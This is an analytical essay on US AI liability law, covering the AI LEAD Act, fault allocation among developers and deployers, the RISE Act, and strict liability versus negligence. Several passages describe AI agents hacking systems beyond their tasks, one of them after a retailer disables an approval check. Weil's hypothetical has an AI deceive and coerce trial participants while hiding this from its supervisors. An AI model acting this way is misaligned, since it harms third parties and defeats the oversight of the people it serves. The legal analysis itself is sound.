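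The bill borrows its rule on safety regulations from the same source. If a system violated an applicable product safety law, the court would have to treat it as defective for the risks that law addresses. Complying with the law would not rule out a defect. Lanphear called this provision biased and more aggressive than the European Union's new product liability directive, which only presumes a defect when a product violates safety requirements. But American courts have long applied a similar rule to other products.

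The rule could make state chatbot laws important in federal lawsuits. A California law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025 requires chatbot operators to maintain a protocol for preventing suicidal content, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. If a court considered this law a product safety law, the parents of a California teenager could prove a defect by showing that the developer had no protocol, without having to debate alternative designs.

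### Warnings, promises and strict liability

To prove a **failure to warn**, the parents would have to show that the developer knew of the risk or should have foreseen it, given the scientific knowledge of the time. Developers would not have to warn about open and obvious risks. The bill presumes that a risk is not obvious to users under 18, but a developer could probably try to prove otherwise. Barnes & Thornburg went further than the text, telling clients that developers could not use the obvious-risk defense at all for these users.

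A **warranty** claim might be simpler. If the developer had described the chatbot as safe for teenagers and it wasn't, the parents would not need to prove carelessness. The bill doesn't expressly require them to have read the promise, but they would have to show that the chatbot's failure to live up to it caused the death. A court would probably dismiss vague praise such as "your caring companion" as salesmanship.

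The fourth claim is the bill's version of **strict liability**. Even a developer that had "exercised all possible care" would be liable for a defective and unreasonably dangerous system. The claim also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse. This would weaken OpenAI's defense that Adam Raine broke its terms of use, since any company can foresee that teenagers will ignore a rule about parental consent.

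But the bill never defines a "defective condition", and its rules on alternative designs refer only to the negligence claim. A court could apply those rules to the strict liability claim anyway, and then the only advantage of that claim would be that the parents would not have to prove carelessness. Or the court could ask whether the chatbot was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect, as courts in some states do. The parents would probably prefer that test because they would not have to propose a better design.

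The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, which endorsed the bill, defends the bill's open-ended approach by arguing that ways of making AI safe may change. That is a good reason not to list required safeguards but a poor one for leaving "defect" undefined, because courts would be uncertain about which legal test to use, not about the technology.

### Free speech and Section 230

According to one of its findings, the bill sets rules for product liability "without implicating expressive speech", but Congress cannot settle a constitutional question with a finding. The bill's broad definition of "design" would help families argue that they are suing over how a company trained its chatbot, but the company could still reply that damages would punish speech.

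Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), a critical article in a libertarian magazine, says it is legally unclear whether free speech protections cover AI companies. FIRE goes further, arguing that the First Amendment protects developing and using chatbots. It objected to a New York bill that would fine providers if a "misleading" or "harmful" reply led to demonstrable harm. The AI LEAD Act would be easier to defend because it does not single out replies in that way.

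The AI LEAD Act's provision on distorted behavior is the most vulnerable to a constitutional challenge. Persuasive speech is meant to change what people do, and a jury asked to identify "highly offensive" changes might punish opinions it disliked. Congress could delete that category of harm without affecting claims over a death. Claims for reputational injury would also have to satisfy the constitutional limits on defamation suits.

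The bill doesn't mention Section 230, and classifying AI systems as products does not repeal that statute, though Barnes & Thornburg reads the classification as ruling out a Section 230 defense. Product claims can sometimes avoid the defense anyway. In 2021 a federal appeals court let parents sue Snap over a filter that displayed a user's speed and had allegedly encouraged their sons to drive dangerously, because the claim did not depend on what other users had posted.

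### Businesses that use someone else's system

A deployer would be liable as a developer if it intentionally misused a system in a way that caused harm, or made a "substantial modification" to it. A substantial modification is a deliberate change that alters the system's purpose, function, design or use and that the developer neither authorized nor reasonably anticipated. Changes that only reduce risk don't count. A deployer would not be liable just for owning or using a system it had licensed.

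For example, a school that licenses a homework chatbot would take on a developer's liability if it removed the crisis messages without permission and offered the chatbot as a counselor, but not if it only added a stricter filter.

The school could have the claim against it dismissed if the developer was a party to the case, was within the court's jurisdiction, and could pay the likely judgment, and if the school had not misused or substantially modified the chatbot. If the developer was insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction, the school could owe everything the developer would have owed. It could then seek repayment from the developer, but that right would be worth little if the developer was bankrupt. This rule protects victims, but it could ruin a deployer that had done nothing wrong.

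One passage on shared fault contradicts itself. If both companies contributed to the harm, each would be "jointly and severally liable" for the portion it caused, but joint and several liability normally lets a victim collect the full amount from either defendant. The sponsors would have to decide which rule they meant.

Deployers would be most at risk of liability if their developer was abroad. Before making a system available in the United States, a foreign developer would have to appoint an agent there to accept court papers. The US attorney general would keep a public register of these agents and could ask a court to stop developers that had not appointed one. Registration would make it easier to start a lawsuit but wouldn't ensure that a foreign company paid, so an American business running a Chinese model could still have to pay in the developer's place.

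### Who could sue and when

The US attorney general, state attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals could sue. They could seek damages, court orders and attorney fees, but only the US attorney general could seek civil penalties.

That list does not include companies. The bill's headings refer to harm "to business or consumer", and its definition of a person includes corporations, but the right to sue belongs to an "individual". In 2012 the Supreme Court interpreted that word in another statute to mean only human beings. On the same reading, Hugging Face could not bring a claim even though the bill covers financial injury. It would also have trouble suing over OpenAI's research model because OpenAI never sold or released it. The use of "individual" looks like a drafting mistake, which the sponsors could fix by replacing the word with "person".

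A plaintiff would have four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, both the harm and its cause. For minors, the four years would start at 18. The bill would also apply to harm that occurred before it became law, if the lawsuit began afterwards. Barnes & Thornburg warned that this could raise due process concerns. Congress can usually make civil laws retroactive if it does so explicitly, as it would here, but companies would have a stronger objection to penalties for past conduct.

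The bill would bar developers and deployers from using their terms and conditions to waive a user's rights, rule out a forum or procedure, or unreasonably limit liability. Developers also could not impose such terms on deployers. The $100 liability cap that a Texas mother described to the Senate would almost certainly be unenforceable. It is less certain that the bill would bar forced arbitration, because it does not mention it. In 2012 the Supreme Court enforced an arbitration clause despite a consumer law that prohibited waivers, reasoning that Congress had not clearly overridden the general law favoring arbitration.

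The bill would override state law only where the two conflicted, and states could adopt stronger protections. Leake & Andersson called it a safety net of minimal protection. A family in a state with generous product liability rules could therefore use both those rules and the federal claim, and companies would not get a single national standard.

### The Future of Life Institute's alternative

The institute's product liability bill would bring the most advanced AI models under each state's existing product liability law and treat their developers as manufacturers. Unlike the institute's strict liability bill, it does not require a minimum amount of harm. It is meant for state legislatures, so it would not need approval from Congress.

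The bill covers a model only if it can handle at least two kinds of intellectual task and could cause death, substantial injury, severe psychological harm or major disruption to infrastructure if it ran without meaningful human control. This would exclude the bank's spreadsheet and most single-purpose tools. The Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), a short summary, describes covered models as trained with 10²⁶ operations, but the bill uses that figure only as one of two ways to qualify as a developer. A smaller companion chatbot could therefore be covered if a court thought it capable of severe psychological harm.

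The bill also deals more directly with OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service. A model would remain a product even if a company delivered it as a service, and its outputs would count as part of the product whether or not anyone foresaw them. A developer could escape liability by proving that someone else's substantial alteration of the model caused the harm. Routine fine-tuning would not count, nor would changes the developer should have known its release would enable.

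The AI LEAD Act leaves "defective" undefined, but Tsalidis gives courts three groups of factors to consider alongside existing tests: whether people could control the model, whether companies had reasonable safety and security measures, and how well the developer had tested the model before release. In the teenager's case, the most useful factors would be the chatbot's safeguards against misuse and the company's monitoring after release. The control factors suit agents better because they concern whether a person could have stepped in to prevent the harm, and a chatbot company might argue that the teenager could have closed the app.

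Developers would also have to keep test results, incident reports and logs of a model's behavior for at least six years. If any of these records were missing, a court could assume that they would have hurt the developer's case. The AI LEAD Act has no similar rule, although Barnes & Thornburg advised companies to keep such records for their own defense. The difference could decide cases in which the family has no other way to find out what the company knew.

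Some critics would still think product liability places too heavy a burden on victims. In promoting its strict liability bill, the Future of Life Institute (2026) called proving negligence or a defect "an impossible burden" while a few companies hold the evidence. The record-keeping rule reduces that burden, but victims would still have to pay experts to interpret the records.

### The bill's status

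The AI LEAD Act appears not to have received a vote since its introduction. As of June 2026, BillTrack50's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) listed the bill's referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee as the last action. Lanphear and Reason both thought the bill unlikely to pass as written.

Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, and Angus King, a Maine independent, became cosponsors of the AI LEAD Act on 18 March 2026, according to PRIA's *AI LEAD Act*. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, joined them the next day, according to PRIA and GovInfo's Congressional Record index entry, *BLACKBURN, MARSHA (a Senator from Tennessee)*.

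The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Durbin, who announced in April 2025 that he would not seek another term, leaves the Senate the same day. Another senator would have to reintroduce it, and as of early December 2026 nobody appears to have publicly committed to doing so.

Hawley is the obvious candidate to lead the bill. His term runs until 2031, and Graham reported that he was still pursuing AI liability in October with the Hawley-Murphy bill on hacking, but as a Republican he will be in the minority. Welch and King, who sits with the Democrats, will also still be in the Senate, and either could lead the bill from the majority side. Blackburn is a less likely sponsor. Axios' *Blackburn rolls out updated AI plan in bid to lead Trump's agenda* (2026) reported in March that she was running for governor and working with the White House on a separate, much broader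 AI bill. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, that draft also includes liability standards for developers and deployers and requires foreign developers to register, so parts of Durbin's approach could return in another bill.

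## Dividing responsibility among developers, businesses and users

Harm done by an AI agent usually has several causes. One company trains the model, another may adapt it, a business deploys it, and a user gives it a task. A break-in can depend both on hacking skills the model learned in training and on the access a business later gave it, so both companies may be partly responsible for the loss.

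Suppose a retailer builds a purchasing agent on a developer's model. An employee asks the agent to find the best price on winter coats. Nobody tells it to hack anything, but it exploits a flaw in a supplier's ordering system to read confidential prices and corrupts the order database in the process. The supplier loses $2 million, including $300,000 spent on investigation and repairs and $1.7 million in lost sales while the system is down.

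### How tort law splits a loss

If a court finds both companies liable for carelessness, a jury assigns percentages of fault, perhaps 50% to the developer, 30% to the retailer and 20% to the supplier, which had put off a security update for months. The agent gets no percentage because it is not a legal person. Under **comparative fault**, the supplier's 20% comes off its damages, leaving $1.6 million. In most states, the supplier would recover nothing if it bore more than half the blame. In a few, including Maryland and Virginia, any carelessness by the supplier could defeat a negligence claim.

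States also differ on how much the supplier can collect from each company. Where liability is **several**, each company pays only its own share, so the developer owes $1 million and the retailer $600,000. Where it is **joint and several**, the supplier can collect the full $1.6 million from either company. The company that pays can then recover the other's share through a claim for **contribution**.

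The difference matters most when one company cannot pay. If the developer is bankrupt, the supplier gets $600,000 from the retailer under several liability and $1.6 million under joint and several liability, even though the jury blamed the retailer for 30% of the loss. Florida generally uses several liability in negligence cases, while California uses joint and several liability for financial losses. Texas makes a defendant pay more than its share only if it bears over half the responsibility, so neither company here would have to.

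Juries have little experience of dividing fault between people and AI systems. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) identifies *Benavides v. Tesla* as the first case in which a US jury held a carmaker liable for a crash involving Tesla's Autopilot. In August 2025, the Florida jury assigned two-thirds of the fault to the driver, who had been reaching for a dropped phone, and one-third to Tesla. Tesla therefore owed about $43 million of the $129 million in compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages. Drexel's Anat Lior told Axios that developers of the most advanced models are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that companies hosting or deploying a model may deserve a share if their choices contributed to the harm.

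### How contracts shift the cost

A developer and its customers can change these shares by contract. One side can deny or limit its responsibility through a disclaimer, or promise to cover the other side's losses through an indemnity.

AI providers' contracts limit what customers can claim from them and make customers cover some claims by others. OpenAI's business terms of November 2023 capped most claims at what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months and made customers cover claims arising from applications they built. Anthropic's 2025 commercial terms had a similar cap and made customers cover claims over uses that broke its rules. Both companies promised to defend customers against certain intellectual property claims, but that promise would not help a retailer whose AI agent had hacked someone. Providers revise these terms often, and large customers can negotiate their own.

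Suppose the retailer accepted a cap and an indemnity like OpenAI's and paid the developer $90,000 last year. The supplier never agreed to those terms, so it can still collect $1 million from the developer. But the developer could demand that $1 million from the retailer under the indemnity. If the retailer had instead paid the full $1.6 million and wanted the developer's share back, the cap might limit its recovery to $90,000. Either way, the retailer would pay nearly everything. But many courts require clear wording before an indemnity covers a company's own negligence, and courts often refuse to enforce caps for gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing.

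The Future of Life Institute objects that developers use such contracts to push liability onto smaller firms, which have little ability to test or fix the model. This criticism is fair when the fault lies in the model, but weaker when the harm comes from access the customer chose to give an agent, because the developer may not know about that access.

The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill would void contracts that shift a frontier developer's liability onto other businesses, according to the institute's summary. The AI LEAD Act is less clear about such contracts. It bars developers from waiving a deployer's rights or unreasonably limiting liability, which would probably invalidate the $90,000 cap. But it does not expressly prohibit indemnities, and a developer could argue that an indemnity leaves its liability to the victim unchanged.

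### Who would pay the supplier

The jury's percentages matter only if the law makes at least one company liable. The table shows how each law would probably treat the companies.

| Law | Developer | Retailer | No clear answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current law | Pays if it was careless and the court accepts this type of loss | Same, but may also have broken its contract with the supplier | Whether corrupted data is property damage |
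| CLAIM Act draft | Pays even if it was careful | Unknown | Whether lost sales count, and whether the retailer is also a developer |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Pays if its safeguards were unreasonable and it should have known the agent could hack | Probably pays nothing | How the companies would split the loss |
| AI LEAD Act | Could be liable for a defect, but the supplier probably cannot sue | Usually leaves the case if the developer can pay | Whether the retailer is also a developer |

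Current law may leave the supplier with most of the loss. The hacking statute is little help because neither company intended the break-in. LawAI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) describes the general negligence duty as a duty to prevent foreseeable *physical* injuries, but most of the supplier's loss is financial. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that courts should extend the duty to economic injury when a model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong. Breaking into a competitor's or supplier's computer to get confidential prices seems to fit that description.

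The supplier's contract with the retailer may be more useful. If the retailer promised to use the ordering system only in authorized ways, the break-in could breach that promise even if nobody was careless. Contract law routinely compensates financial loss, although many commercial contracts exclude lost sales. The supplier could not use this claim against the developer.

A business can also be responsible for what its AI system tells customers. Haykel describes a 2024 decision in which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible after its chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a discount. That decision does not bind US courts, and it concerned bad information, not hacking.

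According to Stanciuc's account of the draft, the CLAIM Act would not require the supplier to prove that the developer was careless. That would help the supplier a lot if the final text covered financial loss. The retailer's position is harder to predict because the retailer built the agent but not the model.

The supplier probably could not sue under the AI LEAD Act because it is a company, not an individual. An attorney general might not be able to recover the supplier's losses either, since the U.S. Senate text provides for compensation "on behalf of individuals". Even if the sponsors let companies sue, the retailer might not get the case against it dismissed. The bill's broad definition of a developer could include the retailer because it built the agent, and the retailer might then be liable for its own design mistakes.

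None of these rules settles who should pay if both companies took every reasonable precaution. IMDA, a Singapore government agency, suggests considering transparency, whether the parties who benefit from an agent also bear its risks, and whether it was reasonable to rely on the agent. The second factor favors the supplier, which had no say in using the agent and gained nothing from it. It is less helpful for choosing between the developer and the retailer, because both profited.

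### If the retailer removed a safeguard

Suppose the agent needed an employee's approval before entering another company's system, and the retailer turned off that check to save time. The supplier would have much better evidence that the retailer was careless, and a jury would probably assign the retailer a larger share of responsibility. Under current law, though, the supplier would still have trouble recovering a financial loss, and turning off the check would not be enough to prove that the retailer intended a break-in.

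The result under the AI LEAD Act would depend on whether disabling the check was a "substantial modification", which excludes changes the developer authorized or reasonably anticipated. If the developer had provided a setting to turn the check off, the retailer's use of it would probably not qualify. If the retailer had instead bypassed a technical block to disable the check, the change might qualify, and the developer could then avoid strict liability for harm caused solely by that change.

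Under the AI Agent Accountability Act, the developer could argue that its safeguards were reasonable when it delivered the model. The fact that the retailer switched off the check would be good evidence against it if the final bill punished reckless deployment, but weaker evidence if the bill required that the retailer knew what the agent would do. The published descriptions of the CLAIM Act do not mention altered agents, so it is unclear whether the developer would still owe the full amount.

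### If the employee asked for the break-in

If the employee had told the agent to break in and copy the prices, the supplier could sue the employee under current hacking law. That law covers repair costs and revenue lost because of a service interruption, so most or all of the $2 million could qualify. The retailer would probably be vicariously liable, because the employee was trying to get it cheaper stock. The retailer would have trouble making the developer pay part of the damages, since many states deny contribution to those who cause harm intentionally.

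The bills would mainly affect the developer's liability. Under the AI Agent Accountability Act, the developer could also be liable if it had no reasonable safeguards against such a request. Under the AI LEAD Act, a deployer that intentionally misused the system would be liable as a developer, but the bill does not specify when an employee's misuse counts as the employer's. The developer might still share liability for a defective system, because the bill's strict liability claim covers foreseeable misuse. It is unconfirmed whether the CLAIM Act has a defense for misuse.

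Many requests will be harder to classify. Axios described an Australian user who asked an AI agent to get them into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped someone else. Wanting a place in the class does not prove that the user intended any hacking.

### If anyone could download the model

Suppose instead that the developer had published the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, and the retailer ran the model on its own computers. Because the developer would not control the agent, a negligence claim against the developer would focus on its decision to release the model. Product liability would be uncertain because courts have not settled how it applies to free AI models.

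Licenses for these models often protect the developer. Meta's Llama 3 license, for example, supplied the model "as is" and required users to indemnify Meta against third-party claims arising from their use. Such a license would not stop the supplier from suing the developer, but it could make the retailer pay the resulting costs.

The AI LEAD Act could have the opposite effect. It covers distribution as well as sale, and changes to a model are authorized if its license lets users modify it. The retailer's modifications might then never count as "substantial", and the developer could remain liable for a version it had never seen. The supplier would still need to show that the design was careless or that the model was defective when the developer released it.

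The CLAIM Act's treatment of open-weight models is unconfirmed, and the result under the AI Agent Accountability Act would depend on how a court viewed removable safeguards. If the retailer rents a cloud company's computers to run the model, the AI LEAD Act might cover the cloud company too, because its definition of a deployer includes anyone who operates a system for a third party's use.

葉 reported that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models, arguing that the models strengthen defenses and increase transparency. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, doubted this. Liability could have a similar effect to a ban if a developer earns nothing from downloads and could owe millions for one misuse. But exempting these developers would leave victims dependent on whatever money the deployer had.

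### Protecting developers under the RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in June 2025 to protect developers from liability when professionals use their tools. The bill appears not to have received a vote and will lapse on 3 January 2027, the day Lummis leaves the Senate.

The U.S. Senate's *S. 2081* (2025) would make a developer immune from civil liability for errors that its AI product makes while a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, is using it to serve a client. Before deployment, the developer would have to publish:

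- a model card, which describes the training data sources, test results, intended uses and limitations
- a model specification, which sets out how the developer configures the model to behave
- clear documentation for professionals on known limitations, the ways the product fails and where it is suitable.

The developer could withhold trade secrets from the specification only if they were unrelated to safety, and it would have to justify each omission in writing. It would have 30 days to update the documents after releasing a new version or discovering a significant new way the product fails. If it missed that deadline and the delay caused harm, it would lose immunity for that harm. Immunity would block state-law claims too, but would not cover recklessness, willful misconduct or fraud.

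The bill would not protect the developer from a lawsuit by the supplier, because the retailer's employee was not a professional serving a client. But suppose the retailer's lawyer had used an AI tool to review a supply contract, and the tool missed a penalty clause that cost the retailer $2 million. The retailer could sue the lawyer for malpractice, but not a developer that had met the bill's conditions.

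Lummis argued that licensed professionals are "ultimately responsible for the advice and decisions they make", according to NBC News. A lawyer who uses an AI tool, for example, chose it, knew the client's needs and could have read the contract. Lawyers also often carry malpractice insurance. Haykel calls offering immunity in exchange for disclosure a "carrot", because it gives companies a reason to be open about their products, which could help others catch problems before they cause harm. The disclosures would be public, so people with no plans to sue could also use them.

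The main objection is that a professional cannot inspect the model. The lawyer can reread the contract, but doing so every time would defeat much of the tool's purpose. A radiologist may not be able to work out why a model missed a tumor. Test results show how often a product fails, not whether it is failing in a particular case. The bill's own findings state that limited transparency makes it difficult for professionals to judge when to use these systems. Its disclosure rules would help only with known weaknesses.

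The RISE Act's immunity would also protect a developer that was careless but not reckless. The retailer could therefore lose its claim against the developer even if careless testing had caused the tool to miss the clause. Malpractice also usually requires carelessness, so if a reasonable lawyer would have trusted the tool, the retailer might not be able to recover from the lawyer either. Existing law protects drug makers more narrowly. In most states, a company that adequately warns doctors about a prescription drug does not have to warn each patient, but patients can still sue if a manufacturing defect harms them.

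In an *Arizona State Law Journal* comment, Pearson (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from the same problem, arguing that AI models are so complex and unpredictable that their end users should be shielded from negligence liability.

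## Whether AI developers should pay when they were careful

The RISE Act would excuse some developers that were careless, while the CLAIM Act draft would reportedly make developers pay for harm their agents cause even if they had taken reasonable care. No legal scholar appears to have commented publicly on the draft by early December 2026, but scholars were already arguing about the rule it seems to contain, which is called strict liability. Gabriel Weil, the Houston law professor, wants strict liability for the most advanced AI systems. He also wants wider use of punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss to punish or deter. Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School defends the negligence rule, under which developers pay only if they were careless, though he would change it in ways that help victims.

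### Risks to strangers

Weil's argument is economic. When a company rents out an AI agent, it earns revenue and its customers save labor, but if the agent wipes a stranger's files, the stranger bears the loss. Economists call this a negative externality and usually recommend making whoever creates the cost pay it. Weil (2025) adds in *The Case for AI Liability* that unhappy customers can switch to a competitor, while strangers have no such leverage. Competition might therefore produce agents that are safe for customers but dangerous for everyone else.

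Governments can also deal with externalities through taxes. A tax suits carbon dioxide because every ton does roughly the same damage, even though nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power plant. Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that the situation is roughly reversed for AI, because nobody knows how much risk a new model adds, but investigators can often trace a specific injury to a specific system. This view of tracing is optimistic for agents, given that Hugging Face could not identify its intruder until OpenAI came forward.

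Ramakrishnan does not dispute that developers impose risks on outsiders. But that alone does not justify strict liability, because negligence law already makes careless companies compensate outsiders they harm. Weil also has to show that negligence law leaves too much harm uncovered.

### What courts count as care

Courts usually define carelessness narrowly. If an SUV driver hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have been enough. Weil expects the same in AI cases. Lawyers would argue over whether a developer ran the standard tests, and a court would probably never consider whether anyone should have released such a poorly understood system.

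In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil imagines that OpenAI does the customary training and testing before releasing a model, and that someone then gets around the safeguards and uses the model to run a huge internet scam. He thinks OpenAI would probably escape liability, even if its engineers had known that the safeguards were unlikely to hold. He seems too pessimistic about the case in which the engineers knew, because a warning from an engineer that a safeguard will fail is the sort of evidence a plaintiff wants. Allegations about similar warnings helped keep Google in the *Garcia* case.

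Courts already apply strict liability to blasting and keeping a pet tiger because these activities are both dangerous and uncommon. Weil wants courts to treat frontier AI development the same way. But it may not count as uncommon, because although only a few companies build frontier models, a great many people use them. Courts have usually declined to apply strict liability to power lines, which few companies operate but almost everyone relies on. A statute like the CLAIM Act would avoid this problem because Congress can impose strict liability on common activities too.

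Weil developed the point about care in response to Anthropic, which wrote to California lawmakers in 2024 about a state bill on frontier AI. The company proposed that a developer should share liability for a catastrophe if its safety plan fell short of best practices and the shortfall contributed to the harm. But in the same letter, it described AI safety as a new field in which best practices are still being researched. Weil concluded that a developer could follow every known practice and still release a model that helps someone shut down a city's power grid. The responsible decision might be to wait for better safeguards, and a developer that expects to pay for harm regardless of its precautions has a financial reason to wait.

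Strict liability could also encourage new safeguards, because a company that must pay for every accident saves money each time it prevents one. Under a negligence rule, a company that already meets the standard of reasonable care gains little in court by inventing better ones.

The break-ins of 2026 are not good evidence for this part of Weil's argument, because OpenAI and Anthropic both admitted failing to take fairly basic precautions.

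### How hard it is to prove carelessness

Ramakrishnan agrees that proof can be a problem. In his example, a chatbot confirms a psychotic user's delusion that his mother is plotting to kill him, and the user then kills her. The allegations in the lawsuits over Suzanne Adams's death are similar. He expects the family in such a case would probably find enough evidence of carelessness to reach a jury, because the chatbot's behavior is so extreme. But the search would cost money and its result would be uncertain, so the family might accept a smaller settlement or never sue.

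His remedy is a "malfunction doctrine", which would let a jury infer carelessness from a model's clearly flawed behavior alone, without expert testimony about how the developer trained or tested the model. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful. The AI LEAD Act would allow a comparable inference for defective designs, but only in product liability cases. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence because it also covers models that a company tests internally, gives away or fails to protect from thieves. OpenAI's research model, which it never sold, would count as an internally tested model.

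Weil replies that strict liability is simpler, because a court would not have to decide what a reasonable developer does in a highly technical field.

Both scholars would therefore make it easier to sue, and their rules would often lead to the same result. But if a developer can show it did everything a reasonable company would do, it would win under Ramakrishnan's rule and lose under Weil's.

### A worked example

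Suppose a developer's agent performs 1 million tasks a year, and one task in 100,000 causes a stranger to lose $2 million. The developer should expect ten accidents a year and $20 million in harm. A $5 million safeguard would prevent eight of those accidents, avoiding $16 million in harm. The combined cost to everyone would fall from $20 million to $9 million, with $5 million spent on the safeguard and $4 million lost in the two remaining accidents.

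Skipping the safeguard is careless under Learned Hand's formula, because the safeguard costs $5 million and would prevent $16 million in harm. If all eight victims could prove negligence, the developer would owe them $16 million, so it would install the safeguard. But if victims could prove negligence in only a quarter of the preventable cases, the developer would owe $4 million, which is $1 million less than the safeguard costs. A developer that cared only about money would then skip it.

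Under strict liability, skipping the safeguard costs the developer $20 million if every victim recovers in full. Installing it costs $9 million, so the developer installs it.

| Rule | Developer's cost without the safeguard | Developer's cost with it | Losses victims bear after the developer's cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, every valid claim succeeds | $16 million | $5 million | $4 million |
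| Negligence, a quarter succeed | $4 million | $5 million | $16 million |
| Strict liability, every victim recovers | $20 million | $9 million | $0 |
| Strict liability, a quarter recover | $5 million | $6 million | $15 million |

Strict liability also needs enforcement, which is why the bottom row matters. A victim who cannot identify the agent or afford a lawyer collects nothing under either rule. Under both rules, the developer in this example installs the safeguard only if victims recover in more than about 31% of the preventable accidents ($5 million ÷ $16 million). Strict liability therefore improves safety here only if having to prove carelessness was the main obstacle to victims' recovery.

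If it was, Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine might be enough. If 40% of claims succeeded instead of 25%, skipping the safeguard would cost the developer $6.4 million, so the developer would buy the safeguard. Larger awards could have the same effect. If only two of the eight victims won, awards of $8 million each would bring the developer's bill back to $16 million.

These figures are hypothetical, and nobody has good data on how often victims of AI agents could prove their cases. Developers also care about their reputations and about the people they might hurt, so companies may install safeguards that this calculation wouldn't justify.

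### The accidents that no safeguard prevents

Two accidents a year still happen after the developer installs the safeguard. The two victims bear the $4 million loss under a negligence rule, and the developer bears it under strict liability.

Many people will first ask whether it is fair to make a careful developer pay. The victims gained nothing from the agent and the developer profited from it, but the developer did nothing wrong. Ramakrishnan mostly sets fairness aside, partly because he finds both the law and ordinary morality divided over when someone should pay without being at fault. He and Weil argue mainly about the effects on safety and innovation.

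The safeguard costs $5 per task when spread over a million tasks, and strict liability raises the total to $9. The developer could pass the extra $4 on to customers, and those who valued the service enough would pay. Weil sees the higher price as useful because liability would start to hold back an AI service only when its risks approached its benefits, which is when he thinks developers ought to slow down.

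That reasoning works if the people who pay for the agent receive most of its benefits. Ramakrishnan objects that foundation models, the general-purpose models behind most current AI systems, also benefit people who pay nothing. An agent that finds security flaws in free software, for instance, protects everyone who uses that software. If developers must pay for all the harm their models cause but cannot charge for all the benefits, they may withhold useful abilities or restrict who can use them.

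Who is right in a given case depends on the size of those outside benefits. Suppose the service earns $7 million a year before safety and accident costs, which total $9 million, and is worth another $6 million to people who do not pay for it. Society gains from keeping the service because its total value of $13 million exceeds its total cost. But the developer would lose $2 million a year under strict liability and close the service, whereas under well-enforced negligence it would make $2 million and continue. If the outside benefits were worth only $1 million, the service would produce $8 million of value at a cost of $9 million, and negligence would keep it running at the victims' expense.

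Weil responds that Congress should pay for the outside benefits directly, through grants, tax credits or prizes. In the first case, a grant of a little over $2 million would keep the service open, and the two victims would still receive their money. He considers letting companies leave accident costs unpaid a badly targeted subsidy, because it helps dangerous services as much as useful ones. This is a good answer in principle, but officials would have to work out which AI services deserve support and how much, and Weil himself doubts that regulators understand the technology as well as the companies do.

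The skeptics expect more damage to innovation. Reason warned that the AI LEAD Act would set back American AI and the economy. Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, noted in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that COVID vaccines, rocket launches and cell towers all had some protection from liability. Software has mostly escaped liability too, and he feared that ordinary tort liability could halt the industry's growth. The examples are suggestive, but they do not show that these technologies would have failed without protection. Congress may have protected them because it already considered them valuable.

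Solowey (2024), an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, raised a narrower objection in *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users' Securities Violations*, which criticized a Senate bill that would have made AI providers liable for users' violations of securities law with less regard for what the providers knew or intended. Solowey argued that negligence depends on whether avoiding the harm would have been a sensible choice for the defendant, and that making the defendant pay when it would not have been departs from long-standing principles. Weil could reply that a developer can always deploy the system less widely or not at all. Courts rarely examine that decision in negligence cases, whereas strict liability would require the developer to pay for harm that results from it.

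### Harm that exceeds what a company owns

In the worked example, the developer faced ten moderate losses that it could afford. Suppose instead that the same $20 million of expected harm comes from a 1-in-50 chance of a single $1 billion disaster, and that the developer is worth $100 million. The safeguard would still cut the risk by 80%.

The developer cannot lose more than the $100 million it owns. Without the safeguard, its expected liability is 2% of that, or $2 million. With the safeguard, its expected liability falls to $0.4 million, but the safeguard costs $5 million, for a total of $5.4 million. Even under perfectly enforced strict liability, the developer would therefore skip the safeguard, as would any developer worth less than about $313 million. The largest AI companies are worth far more than that, but an AI system that helped someone start a pandemic could do more damage than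 any company could pay for.

**Compulsory insurance** is Weil's main answer for developers that could not pay for a large but insurable loss. If the law required this developer to carry $1 billion of coverage, an insurer would charge at least $20 million a year without the safeguard and $4 million with it, so the safeguard would again be worth buying. Weil would require more coverage for models with more dangerous abilities. A developer could not deploy a model unless it found a policy it could afford or raised enough capital to cover the risk itself.

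Insurance would also help with a developer that underestimates its own risks. A company that believes its agent is harmless will not worry about lawsuits, but it would still have to convince an insurer. Requiring insurance works only if insurers will sell the coverage and can tell good safeguards from bad ones. If they charged every developer the same price, developers would not save money by being safer. Weil concedes that requiring insurance before deployment is partly regulation.

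He proposes **punitive damages** to address disasters too large to insure. When smaller accidents happen, courts would charge developers for the catastrophes they risked. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million.

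The jury also finds that deploying such a deceptive system created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The calculation is

0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion

so each of the 100 participants would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of $100,000 in compensation. The developer would then have a reason to care about the catastrophe before it happened, even though no court could collect $1 trillion afterwards.

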